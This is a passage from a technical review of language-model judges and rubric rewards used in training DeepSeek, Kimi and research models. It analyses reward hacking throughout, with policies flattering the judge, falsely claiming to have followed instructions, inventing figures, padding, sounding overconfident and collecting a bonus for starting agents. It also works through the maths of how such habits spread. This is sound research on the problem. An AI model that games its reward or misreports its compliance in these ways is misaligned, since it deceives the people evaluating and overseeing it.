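| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered votes | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

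With filtered votes, a 27-billion-parameter judge averaged higher than GPT-4o. Eight votes were enough for most of the benefit of voting. With eight, the judge averaged 70.6 without the filter and 72.0 with it.

The paper also argues that more votes can replace a larger model. On Reward Bench, 32 unfiltered votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5, about the same as one judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version. But the larger judge was fine-tuned on only 50,000 sampled judgments and had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

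DeepSeek-GRM was weakest on tasks with known answers. PPE asks the judge to choose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. On PPE's programming problems, DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1% with one judgment and 49.9% with 32 votes, while the preference reward model scored 68.8%. Voting can average out random mistakes, but it can't add knowledge the judge lacks. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct solution, its accuracy rose to 86.6% on programming and from 59.8% to 91.6% across the correctness tests.

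The researchers also read ten of the judge's errors from each benchmark. The principles were usually sensible, and most of the mistakes came from how the judge applied them, for example when a task required counting, matching patterns or expert knowledge.

In one of the published failures, a user had complained that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. One answer said that the model had no live data and explained where to find it. The other presented a table of "updated real-time prices". The judge credited the table with accurate prices, which it had no way to check, but still scored the candid answer higher, 7 to 5. The paper counts this as an error because the benchmark's label favors the table. Both the label and the credit for accuracy are questionable. A policy trained against this judge could learn to invent figures because they earn points.

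### Why accuracy on fixed answers doesn't predict safety in training

All these results measure accuracy on fixed sets of answers. None of the answers came from a policy trained against DeepSeek-GRM, because Liu and colleagues didn't train one and leave that to future work. They note in an appendix that generative judges are much slower than models that output only a score, which limits their use in large-scale reinforcement learning.

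Accuracy on a benchmark is an average over the kinds of answers in it. Training changes how common each kind is, and it favors the kinds that the judge overrates. Let q be the share of answers with some feature that fools the judge, such as a false claim to have checked the sources. The judge's accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the feature + q × accuracy with it

As an invented example, suppose the judge is right about 90% of ordinary answers but only 20% of answers that make the false claim. If 2% of benchmark answers make the claim, its overall accuracy is 88.6%, which looks good.

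Suppose we train a policy against this judge, starting from the same 2%. Under a simple KL penalty of strength β, a fully optimized policy multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward the feature earns, other things being equal. If Δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 148. The share of answers with the false claim rises from 2% to about 75%, and the judge's accuracy falls to about 37%. Its benchmark score would still be 88.6%, because the judge itself hasn't changed.

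Voting mainly reduces random mistakes, which a policy can't learn to exploit. If the judge accepts the false claim in nearly every sample, a vote over 32 samples will repeat the mistake. The filter could catch some of these cases, but it is also a learned model that makes consistent errors, and it has never been tested on answers from a policy trained to get past it.

Benchmarks also tend to contain answers from different models, or pairs that clearly differ in quality. Late in training, the judge has to compare several answers from one policy that may be nearly identical, and its accuracy on easy comparisons is a poor guide to its accuracy on these harder ones.

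Benchmark accuracy is still useful for rejecting bad judges, because a policy will learn little about programming from a judge that can't tell good programs from bad ones at the start. To find out whether a good judge stays reliable, developers have to keep checking it on the policy's latest answers. Experiments with fixed rubrics have since found judge errors that grow during training. Developers can also update the judge during the run, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.

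### The limit on preference rewards in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used a language model as a judge before it developed DeepSeek-GRM. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used V3 with voting to give feedback on open-ended questions. The evidence for that choice was again accuracy on fixed answers. V3 scored 87.0 on Reward Bench, or 89.6 with six votes.

For the reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used reward models that output a single score. To get training data for the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe.

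Despite these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage, because more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". The supporting graph shows the helpfulness reward rising as Codeforces results fall. It is one of the few published curves from a large developer that compare a training reward with an outside measure.

However, Codeforces tests programming, while the reward model scored general helpfulness. Training on general requests could weaken programming skill even with a perfect reward. The graph shows that the reward was a poor measure of the model's overall quality, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers to general requests also got worse.

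The finished model did well on general requests. Over the whole second stage, its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The Arena-Hard result is not fully independent of the training, because DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Human votes are better evidence, and a week after release DeepSeek-R1 tied for first in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models. These results support using a short phase of preference rewards, but they don't show what 400 more steps would have done.

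We can't infer from this limit how long a rubric judge would last, since these reward models had no written criteria. But *DeepSeek-R1* gives a broader explanation, warning that any reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For tasks without a reliable signal, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

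DeepSeek did use a generative judge to filter supervised data. DeepSeek-V3 compared some of the model's answers with known solutions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. This use was safer because the judge was given the solutions and the model wasn't repeatedly optimized against the judge's verdicts.

### Rubrics in DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had moved rubric judging into its main reinforcement learning. For general tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a generative reward model in which "each prompt has its own rubrics for evaluation". Reasoning and agent tasks instead get an outcome reward checked by a program, a length penalty, and a reward for sticking to one language.

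DeepSeek also used rubrics to train search agents, which look up information on the web. Most of its method for building the training data concerns questions with verified answers. DeepSeek added requests from its existing helpfulness data where a search tool was useful, wrote detailed rubrics for them, and had a generative reward model score the responses. It said it aimed to reward both factual reliability and practical helpfulness.

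DeepSeek trained the model for "thousands of steps", far more than the 400 steps with preference rewards in *DeepSeek-R1*. But these steps were in a single stage that mixed reasoning, agent and general tasks, and the report doesn't give the rubric reward's share. The step count is therefore a poor measure of how hard the policy optimized against rubrics. If general tasks made up 5% of each batch, the policy would have been trained much less against the rubric judge than if they made up half.

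Several anchors were in place:

- Before this stage, DeepSeek trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and search, and the main model learned from data they had produced.
- The program-checked tasks continued alongside the rubric tasks, so a policy that lost its reasoning ability while pleasing the rubric judge would also lose reward.
- A KL penalty limited drift, with a strength that varied by subject. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics, but the report gives no value for general tasks.

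The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. For the earlier group of four nearly equal rewards, this cuts the largest advantage from 1.41 to 0.02. The judge's small errors late in training therefore change the policy much less, although *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't present the change as a defense against reward hacking.

Much of the report's discussion of stability is about problems other than the policy exploiting its judge. For example, DeepSeek ignores some low-scoring answers if the policy has changed too much since generating them. It also trains on each answer using the same parts of the network that produced it. These measures can stop a run from breaking down, but a policy can exploit a judge even while every training curve looks smooth.

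The published results don't settle whether that happened. The main comparison covers knowledge, mathematics, programming, search and tool use, but it has no tests of open-ended writing or advice, where the rubric reward mattered most. An experimental version of V3.2 and its predecessor received similar ratings from voters on Chatbot Arena. DeepSeek used that comparison to test a new attention mechanism, and both models had the same post-training strategy, so it can't isolate the effect of rubrics. The report has no plot of the judge's score against an independent measure of quality, and no experiment that removes the rubric reward or its anchors.

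DeepSeek also trained a variant called Speciale, which reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data, so its results aren't evidence about rubrics for general tasks.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different way of combining skills. DeepSeek trains a separate expert for each area, including mathematics, programming, agent tasks and instruction following. It trains each expert first on supervised examples and then with GRPO, guided by "reward models tailored to specific success criteria". A single model then learns from all the experts by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and is trained to reduce the KL divergence between its output distribution and the experts'.

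In this last stage, the single model is trained to match the experts rather than to raise a judge's score. This should limit further exploitation of a judge, because moving away from the experts increases the loss, but it wouldn't remove bad habits that an expert had already learned. If the instruction-following expert had learned to pad its answers for a higher score, the final model would learn to pad too, so the length and safeguards of each expert's training still matter.

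## Kimi K2's self-critique rubric reward

If the judge never changes, the policy can exploit the same mistakes by the judge throughout training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to correct the judge while the policy was learning from it. Its report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes using this "self-critique rubric reward" to train an open model with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot used the reward for tasks with no definite answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, and trained on them together with mathematics, programming and other tasks with verifiable rewards.

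### How the loop works

The policy and the judge, which the report calls the critic, both come from K2. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. Moonshot had prepared the model for judging by including public and in-house preference data in supervised fine-tuning.

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps training the judge on the policy's latest attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. For example, if the policy writes one correct and one incorrect solution to an equation, the judge could learn to prefer the correct one. The Kimi K2 report doesn't explain exactly how this training works. DeepSeek-GRM also learned from answers with known labels, but those answers came from existing sets rather than from a policy it was scoring.

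The report does not specify whether the policy and the judge share parameters during the run. If they do, an update that makes the policy favor a certain style also changes the judge, and may lead it to score that style higher.

The report also doesn't explain how a ranking becomes a numerical reward. The simplest method would be to reward each answer with the share of its comparisons that it wins. If four answers were each compared with the other three, a consistent judge would give them rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The average would be 1/2 at every step of the run, whether the answers were getting better or worse, so developers couldn't use it to track progress, as they usually do with training reward. To see whether the proxy score was rising, Moonshot would have to compare new answers with those of a fixed earlier checkpoint.

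Ranking answers against each other also means the policy can always gain more reward, because some answer comes first even if all of them satisfy every criterion. With OpenAI's RBR, the policy has little more reward to gain once it reliably follows the rules.

### The rubrics

Moonshot published three core rubrics, which express general values, and two prescriptive rubrics, which it wrote to eliminate reward hacking. Its data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

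| Rubric | Type | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and Relevance | Core | A concise answer that fully addresses the request, without long lists unless necessary, and with a single clear choice when the user expects one |
| Conversational Fluency and Engagement | Core | Natural dialogue, relevant observations, sparing use of follow-up questions, and a tone that suits the context |
| Objective and Grounded Interaction | Core | Focus on the task, without flattery or remarks about the question or the conversation |
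| Initial Praise | Prescriptive | No compliments to the user or the question at the start |
| Explicit Justification | Prescriptive | No statements about why the answer is good or how it met the request |

The rule on initial praise targets flattery. An opening such as "Good question!" adds nothing to the answer, but it may win over a judge trained on human preferences. The rule on justification targets statements about how good the answer is. A closing line like "This covers every part of your question in a balanced way" does little for the reader, but it could persuade a judge that the answer is complete. The rule still permits describing the content, as in "the table lists prices by year".

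Both rules are narrow, which should make them easy to apply but also makes them easy to get around. For example, a policy could move its compliment to the second paragraph, where the rule on openings doesn't apply and only the broader core rubric discourages it. Rules like these can stop the tricks Moonshot already knew about, but Moonshot would have to add another rule for each new trick.

Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but the judge may weigh the others against its own "internal priors", as the report calls them. This helps when a criterion doesn't make sense for a prompt, but it also makes the reward harder to inspect, because part of it depends on the judge's unwritten preferences.

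### The warning about overconfidence

Moonshot warns that its rubrics may favor answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. It attributes this risk to prescriptive rules that penalize disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to a preference for a single clear answer, which can make the policy less likely to present several views. But neither of the two published prescriptive rules mentions hedging, so either the list is incomplete or the judge applies the rule on justification more broadly than its wording suggests.

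Suppose a user asks whether to repair or sell an old car, without describing its condition. One answer says "Sell it" and gives a reason. Another explains that the choice depends on the repair bill and the car's value. A judge could reasonably prefer the first answer under Clarity and Relevance, which asks for a well-defined choice. This kind of failure can happen even when the judge applies the rubric correctly, so a stronger judge with the same rubric might make the same choice.

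The benchmark results don't show how often K2 overstates its certainty. K2 answered 31.0% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but that figure doesn't distinguish a confident wrong answer from an "I don't know". K2 did well on three factuality tests, including 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, but these check whether an answer stays faithful to a source document. A better test would compare how certain K2 sounds with how often it is right, before and after training on the rubrics. Moonshot suggests future versions could treat uncertainty more carefully.

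### An objective that limits each update

Moonshot took the training objective from its earlier model Kimi K1.5. For each prompt x, the previous policy writes K answers, y₁ to y_K. Training then minimizes the average over these answers of

[ r(x, y_i) − r̄(x) − τ log( π_new(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) ) ]²

Here r is the reward for an answer and r̄ is the mean reward of the group. The answer's probability is π_old under the previous policy and π_new under the policy in training, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

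The loss for an answer is zero when

π_new / π_old = exp((r − r̄) / τ)

This ratio is therefore the target for the update. For example, if τ is 0.5 (an invented value) and the reward is the share of comparisons won, an answer that wins every comparison has a reward of 1 against a mean of 0.5. Its probability should rise to about 2.7 times its old value. The probability of an answer that loses every comparison should fall to about 0.37 times its old value. A larger τ brings both ratios closer to 1.

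The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each update but not its total distance from the starting policy, because after each round the updated policy becomes the new π_old and can move just as far again. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's penalty had a similar weakness, although its reference policy was updated less often.

The difference can be large over a long run. Suppose the judge mistakenly adds 0.05 to the reward of any answer with some habit, such as a solemn closing sentence. If each round reaches its target, the odds of the habit rise by a factor of exp(0.05/0.5), or about 1.1, per round. After 50 rounds the total factor is exp(5), or about 148, so a habit that began in 2% of answers would appear in about 75%. If the same penalty were measured from the starting model, the share would stay at about 2.2% however long the run lasted.

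More generally, T rounds with a penalty of τ against the previous policy have the same effect as one full optimization with a penalty of τ/T against the starting model. In the example, the penalty of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of only 0.01. Real updates usually fall short of their targets, so the habit would probably spread more slowly. The calculation also assumes that the judge keeps overrating the habit. If Moonshot's updates correct the judge in time, the habit stops spreading.

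Like the version of GRPO in DeepSeek-V3.2, this objective doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it doesn't magnify small differences in absolute scores. A reward based on rankings could still magnify small differences between answers. If the judge picks a winner in every pair, four nearly identical answers get the same rewards as four very different ones.

### Other limits on the policy

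Moonshot added several measures to keep performance improving on all kinds of tasks. None was solely for the rubric reward, but each could affect how the policy exploits the judge.

- **Token budgets.** Each type of task has a maximum answer length. If an answer runs over, Moonshot cuts it off and applies a penalty. The stated purpose is to save computing costs, but the limit also blocks the crudest form of padding. Within the budget, padding can still pay.
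- **Supervised examples.** Alongside the reward objective, the policy trains on a set of hand-picked, high-quality examples. Moonshot added this loss, which it calls the PTX loss, so that the policy wouldn't forget valuable data or overfit to the tasks in reinforcement learning.
- **Temperature decay.** Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Moonshot starts high, so that the policy tries varied answers, and lowers the temperature later to get more consistent ones. This helps the policy settle, but it could settle on a bad habit as easily as a good one. Less varied answers may also be harder for the judge to rank.
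- **Joint training on verifiable tasks.** These include mathematics, logic puzzles and software problems with unit tests. As in DeepSeek-V3.2, they protect the skills they test, but a policy can write worse poems without getting worse at equations.
- **A check for false claims of compliance.** In instruction-following tasks, a program checks requirements such as length, and a language model judges those that need interpretation. Moonshot added a "hack-check layer" to catch answers that claim to have followed an instruction when they haven't.

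The supervised examples and the verifiable tasks constrain the policy most here, because they train it toward the same targets throughout the run. How much they constrain it depends on their share of the training, which the Kimi K2 report doesn't give.

The hack check deals with a serious weakness of language model judges, which can reward a response for falsely claiming to have followed an instruction. For example, if a user asks for a summary that avoids the original author's bias, the policy might write a biased summary and add "I have removed all biased language." The report doesn't describe how the check works or how often it finds a problem, and mentions it only for instruction following. For open-ended prompts, the rule on justification covers some of the same cases.

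### Does skill at checking answers carry over?

Moonshot's central claim is that the judge gets better at subjective tasks by learning from verifiable ones. It says that the process "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data" and that this makes training on complex goals robust and scalable.

Training the judge on verifiable tasks could plausibly improve its judgments of open-ended answers. These answers often contain facts, calculations and chains of reasoning, so a judge that learns to find mistakes in a proof may also find them in an essay about taxes. Verifiable tasks also train the judge not to rely on style, because some wrong solutions are polished and confident and some correct ones are clumsy. The judge might then be less likely to favor a polished but empty essay.

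The claim holds only if the judge's mistakes on the two kinds of task have something in common. Learning to catch arithmetic errors won't help the judge much in deciding whether a joke is funny or a condolence letter is tactful. A judge that had learned to disregard style might even get worse at judging poems, since style is a large part of a poem's quality.

The judge must also apply what it learns to tasks other than the ones it was trained on. It can easily tell an equation from a request for a poem, so it could become stricter about equations without judging poems any differently. A judge's skill can vary widely between tasks. DeepSeek-GRM, for example, did well on chat benchmarks but was no better than chance at choosing between programs.

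Even if some skill carries over, the argument is weakest in assuming that the updates cover the habits the policy is learning. The policy's latest answers to verifiable prompts go into the judge's training, but its latest poems and advice provide no verified labels. If the policy learns to follow each poem with a paragraph about its deep themes, that habit may never appear in its solutions to equations, and the updates would not train the judge to stop rewarding it.

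The labels used to update the judge must also be reliable. *Kimi K2* uses "verifiable" for more than checks with a definite answer. Its section on verifiable rewards includes a language model that judges instruction following, a trained model that looks for claims the context doesn't support, and a safety judge that applies a rubric. The report doesn't specify which of these tasks supply examples for updating the judge. If all of them do, some of the supposedly verified labels are other language models' judgments.

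Testing the claim would require at least two runs from the same starting point. In one, the judge would stay as it was after supervised fine-tuning. In the other, Moonshot would update it on verifiable tasks. Both policies would train on the same prompts, including the verifiable tasks, because those could improve the policy's writing even if they did nothing for the judge. At several checkpoints, people would compare pairs of open-ended answers, one from each policy, without knowing which policy wrote which. Researchers would measure how often each judge agreed with the people and which policy the people preferred.

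If Moonshot is right, the updated judge should agree with people more often, and its advantage should last or grow as the policy changes. A third run, with a judge that gets the same amount of extra training on human preferences, would show whether verifiable tasks help beyond the effect of extra training. Researchers could also add a known trick, such as a sentence of self-praise, to ordinary answers and see whether the updated judge rewards it less.

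The report contains no experiment of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from the next model in the series. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised scores on text-only tests, from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Training on one kind of problem can therefore help a policy solve another. But both kinds have known answers, and the tests measured how well the model solves problems rather than how well it judges answers.

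### Results at the end of training

The finished K2 did well on open-ended tasks. Arena-Hard v2.0, in which a language model judges the answers, gave these win rates:

| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.7% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.9% | 59.3% |

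An appendix to the report describes both of K2's results as state of the art, but Claude Opus 4 scores higher on hard prompts in the report's table. K2 does have a large lead in creative writing, at 12 points over the next model. Creative writing is one of the tasks for which Moonshot introduced the self-critique reward. The reward may have made K2 a better writer, or it may have trained it to produce text that language model judges score highly, and a benchmark judged by a language model can't easily distinguish the two.

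Moonshot also tested K2 on its own collection of real Chinese user queries. K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o and lost 17.0%. It won 64.6% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 59.6% against DeepSeek-V3-0324, with similar loss rates. Moonshot restricts access to the queries to prevent overfitting, which should keep them out of the training data. But Moonshot designed both the rubrics and the test, so they may reflect the same tastes. Moonshot doesn't state in its report whether people or a language model judged the answers.

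Human votes are the most independent evidence. On July 17, 2025, after more than 3,000 blind votes, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena (also called Chatbot Arena). The voters had no part in training K2, so their liking its answers makes it unlikely that K2 had only learned to please its own judge. The votes are less useful for detecting overconfidence, because voters who don't know the right answer may also prefer the one that sounds sure.

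All these results come from the finished model. The report has no curve of open-ended quality during reinforcement learning, and it gives neither the number of steps nor the KL divergence from the starting model.

The Kimi K2 report also has no experiment that removes the rubric reward, so readers can't tell how much of K2's success came from it. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from 15.5 trillion tokens of text and a large set of supervised examples. To make the examples of software tool use, Moonshot generated tasks with rubrics that defined success, and a language model judge discarded the attempts that failed them. Some of the benefit of rubrics may therefore have come from filtering data rather than from the reward.

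Moonshot describes the first stage of training, in which K2 learned from text, far more completely than it describes the rubric reward. It plotted the loss at every step and trained small models with and without a safeguard against numerical instability. Training even a small model with and without the rubric reward would answer many questions that the final results leave open.

### Changes in later Kimi models

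For K2.5, Moonshot extended the approach from conversation to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents and designs. It supplements verified rewards with generative reward models that score qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of a finished product. A coding agent, for example, could earn one reward for passing its tests and another for following the user's wishes. The verified reward anchors training on the same task that the reward model scores, whereas K2's verifiable tasks were mostly separate from its open-ended ones.

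Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics suited to different contexts, to reduce reward hacking and overfitting to a single preference signal. This should help against tricks that satisfy only one rubric, but training could still reinforce a trick that satisfies all of them, such as sounding more certain than the evidence allows. Other researchers have since tested methods that change the rubric during a training run.

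The K2.5 objective still penalizes distance from the previous policy. Moonshot added a limit that excludes a token from the update if its probability has changed too much since the policy generated the answer. Moonshot found this limit essential for stable training on long tasks with tools, but both the limit and the penalty reset with each new batch of answers.

Token budgets are a safeguard, but they can also have side effects. Models trained under rigid budgets often couldn't use extra tokens on harder problems and cut their reasoning short, which Moonshot calls "length-overfitting". Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between training phases with and without a budget. In the budget phase, the limit applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. When Moonshot tried Toggle on K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, output became 25% to 30% shorter with almost no loss of performance.

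K2.5 also provides a clear example of reward hacking, although the reward didn't use a rubric. Moonshot trained a coordinating model to divide work among several agents and gave it a bonus for starting them. The coordinator could collect the bonus by starting many agents without dividing the work usefully. Moonshot added a reward for subtasks that the agents completed, then gradually reduced both bonuses to zero, so only the quality of the result counted by the end. A developer could phase out a rubric reward in the same way if it had a better measure of the final result, but open-ended tasks usually lack one.

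In *Kimi K2.5*'s graphs of reinforcement learning on visual tasks, scores on four benchmarks kept rising as Moonshot used more computing power. Most of the rewards for those tasks came from comparing an answer with a known solution. The graphs are good evidence that long training can work with such rewards, but they can't show how reliable a rubric judge would be in training that long.

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes Moonshot's next major model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its reinforcement learning covers general, agent and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to a published summary of the paper, Moonshot trained separate policies for these areas and effort levels, then combined them into one model by on-policy distillation. As with DeepSeek-V4, the final model could inherit bad behavior from the separate policies.

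## Prompt-specific checklists in the Rubrics as Rewards study and in released models

Moonshot's core rubrics are the same for every conversation, so they can cover general qualities such as clarity but not details specific to one prompt, such as the correct drug dose. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI gave each prompt its own checklist and used the judge's assessment of the response against it as the whole reward, without a preference reward model or verifiable tasks. Their study therefore isolates the effect of a rubric reward better than the reports from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

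### From a reference answer to a reward

GPT-4o wrote the checklists for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini wrote those for about 20,000 science questions. Each prompt included the question, a reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 items. The checklists averaged 7.5 items. Each item is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall, meaning a common mistake, and has to make sense on its own so that a judge can check it without outside knowledge.

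The researchers tried two ways of turning a checklist into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each item. If c_j is 1 when the answer meets item j and 0 when it doesn't, and w_j is the item's weight, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. They don't have to set a weight for each item, but this leaves the weighting to the judge, which can also reward qualities that aren't on the list.

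One medical question in the paper concerns a man of 65 kg with severe acidosis and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky. The checklist has seven items:

| Item | Category | Training weight |
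|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

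The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every item except the step-by-step calculation and the patient's blood values loses 1.4 and scores 3.9/5.3, or about 0.74.

An answer that recommends the full 780 mEq at once, without a warning, fails the dose item, the explanation of the partial dose and the pitfall. It can still earn a weighted share of 2.7/5.3, or about 0.51 of the maximum reward, even though the instructions for writing the checklists describe an answer that lacks an essential item as invalid. If every answer in a GRPO group recommends the dangerous dose, the policy learns to present that dose more thoroughly.

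The pitfall item, which the table above rewords, has another problem. The published version begins "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection. Taken literally, this means that an answer meets the item by omitting the warning, and would earn credit for it because the item has a positive weight of 0.9. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", but their instructions to the rubric writer require each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to have a negative weight. They don't explain how they reconciled the two. Pitfalls make up about 13% of the medical items, so the wording could affect a noticeable part of the reward under explicit aggregation.

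### A 300-step run

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with GRPO for 300 steps, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The batch size was 96, with 16 answers to each prompt. The list of settings includes no KL coefficient, so readers can't tell whether a KL penalty limited drift.

Rubrics as Rewards also doesn't specify whether the 96 items in a batch are prompts or answers. If they are prompts, the run used 28,800, or about 1.4 passes through the medical set. If they are answers, each step covered only six prompts and the whole run covered 1,800, less than a tenth of the set. Either way, the policy had little chance to learn the weaknesses of any one checklist, although it could still learn habits that raise scores on many of them.

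Implicit aggregation gave the best results. The rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions) than the main baseline, a policy trained on a judge's direct 1-to-10 score without a checklist. Its lead was much smaller over a policy whose judge saw the reference answer before giving a 1-to-10 score. Prompt-specific checklists also worked better than a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as "concise" and "correct".

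GPQA-Diamond has known answers, so that gain is unlikely to come from learning what a judge scores highly. The HealthBench result is less independent of the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, because the same model applied the physicians' criteria.

### How much comes from the reference answer?

In a further set of experiments, the researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

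| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's direct score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklists written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklists written by people | 34.8% |
| Checklists written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a checklist produced most of the improvement over direct scoring. "Rubrics as Rewards" describes even the weakest checklist method as significantly better than using the reference answer alone, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Writing the checklist from the reference answer added about 4 more points, and those checklists did as well as the human-written ones.

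Which model wrote the checklists mattered less. Without reference answers, training with GPT-4o's checklists led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.1% to 32.7% for those from five other models. Checklists from a model with 7 billion parameters were nearly as useful as those from o3-mini. Using a small model could lower costs, but the method still depends on a supply of good answers, which developers may lack for the hardest open-ended tasks.

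Policies scored 37.2% both with and without pitfall items. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, while keeping only essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Small differences may be noise, because two policies trained with apparently similar checklists scored 35.9% and 37.2% in different experiments. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing pitfalls in advance has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make. That difficulty would matter more in a longer run, since the policy's mistakes change as it learns what the judge rewards.

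### Stability across judges

Gunjal and colleagues describe the rubric reward as a stable training signal. They mean that it works with judges of different sizes, not that quality holds up as training continues. They trained policies with four judges and compared checklists with direct scoring:

| Judge | With checklist | Direct score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
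| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The checklist helped the smallest judge most and made almost no difference with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The scores span 2.9 points with checklists and 3.4 without, which is only modest support for the claim that checklists made results more consistent.

Rubrics as Rewards does not plot quality during training. Its figures show the method, the results of the finished policies and the accuracy of judges on fixed pairs of answers, so readers can't tell whether quality peaked before step 300. Scale AI followed this study with longer runs in 2026.

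### Checklists without online training

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists directly with preference reward models. They wrote checklists for 130,000 real user requests. They had models of different sizes answer each request, then asked a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to list the ways an answer could fail. The same large model scored answers on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce random variation. Where a program could check an item, such as the number of commas, they averaged the program's result with the model's score.

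The policy was trained offline, on answers written and scored before training began. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. They then trained for two epochs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. A policy trained this way can pick up bad habits that already score well in the data, but it can't try new ones during training and be rewarded for them by the judge.

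Even so, reward hacking appeared in the first experiments. Some trained models produced an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. In response, the researchers gave every checklist a maximum-weight item that required the answer to address the request directly and suit its context.

The results support a narrower claim than the title. Of the methods they tested, checklist training was the only one that improved the model on all five benchmarks. A preference reward model called Skywork did better on two of them:

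| Benchmark | Starting model | Checklists | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, by prompt) | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

The first three benchmarks test whether an answer follows particular instructions, which is close to what a checklist measures. The other two test general helpfulness. Chen and colleagues nevertheless cite the study in their survey as part of the evidence that checklists "consistently" outperform reward models that give a single score.

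Skywork was also the more accurate judge on Reward Bench, scoring 89.9 to 80.7 on difficult chat comparisons, but training with it lowered the policy's results on IFEval's strict measure and on FollowBench. This fits the earlier point about DeepSeek-GRM that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicts how well it works in training.

### Baichuan's medical models

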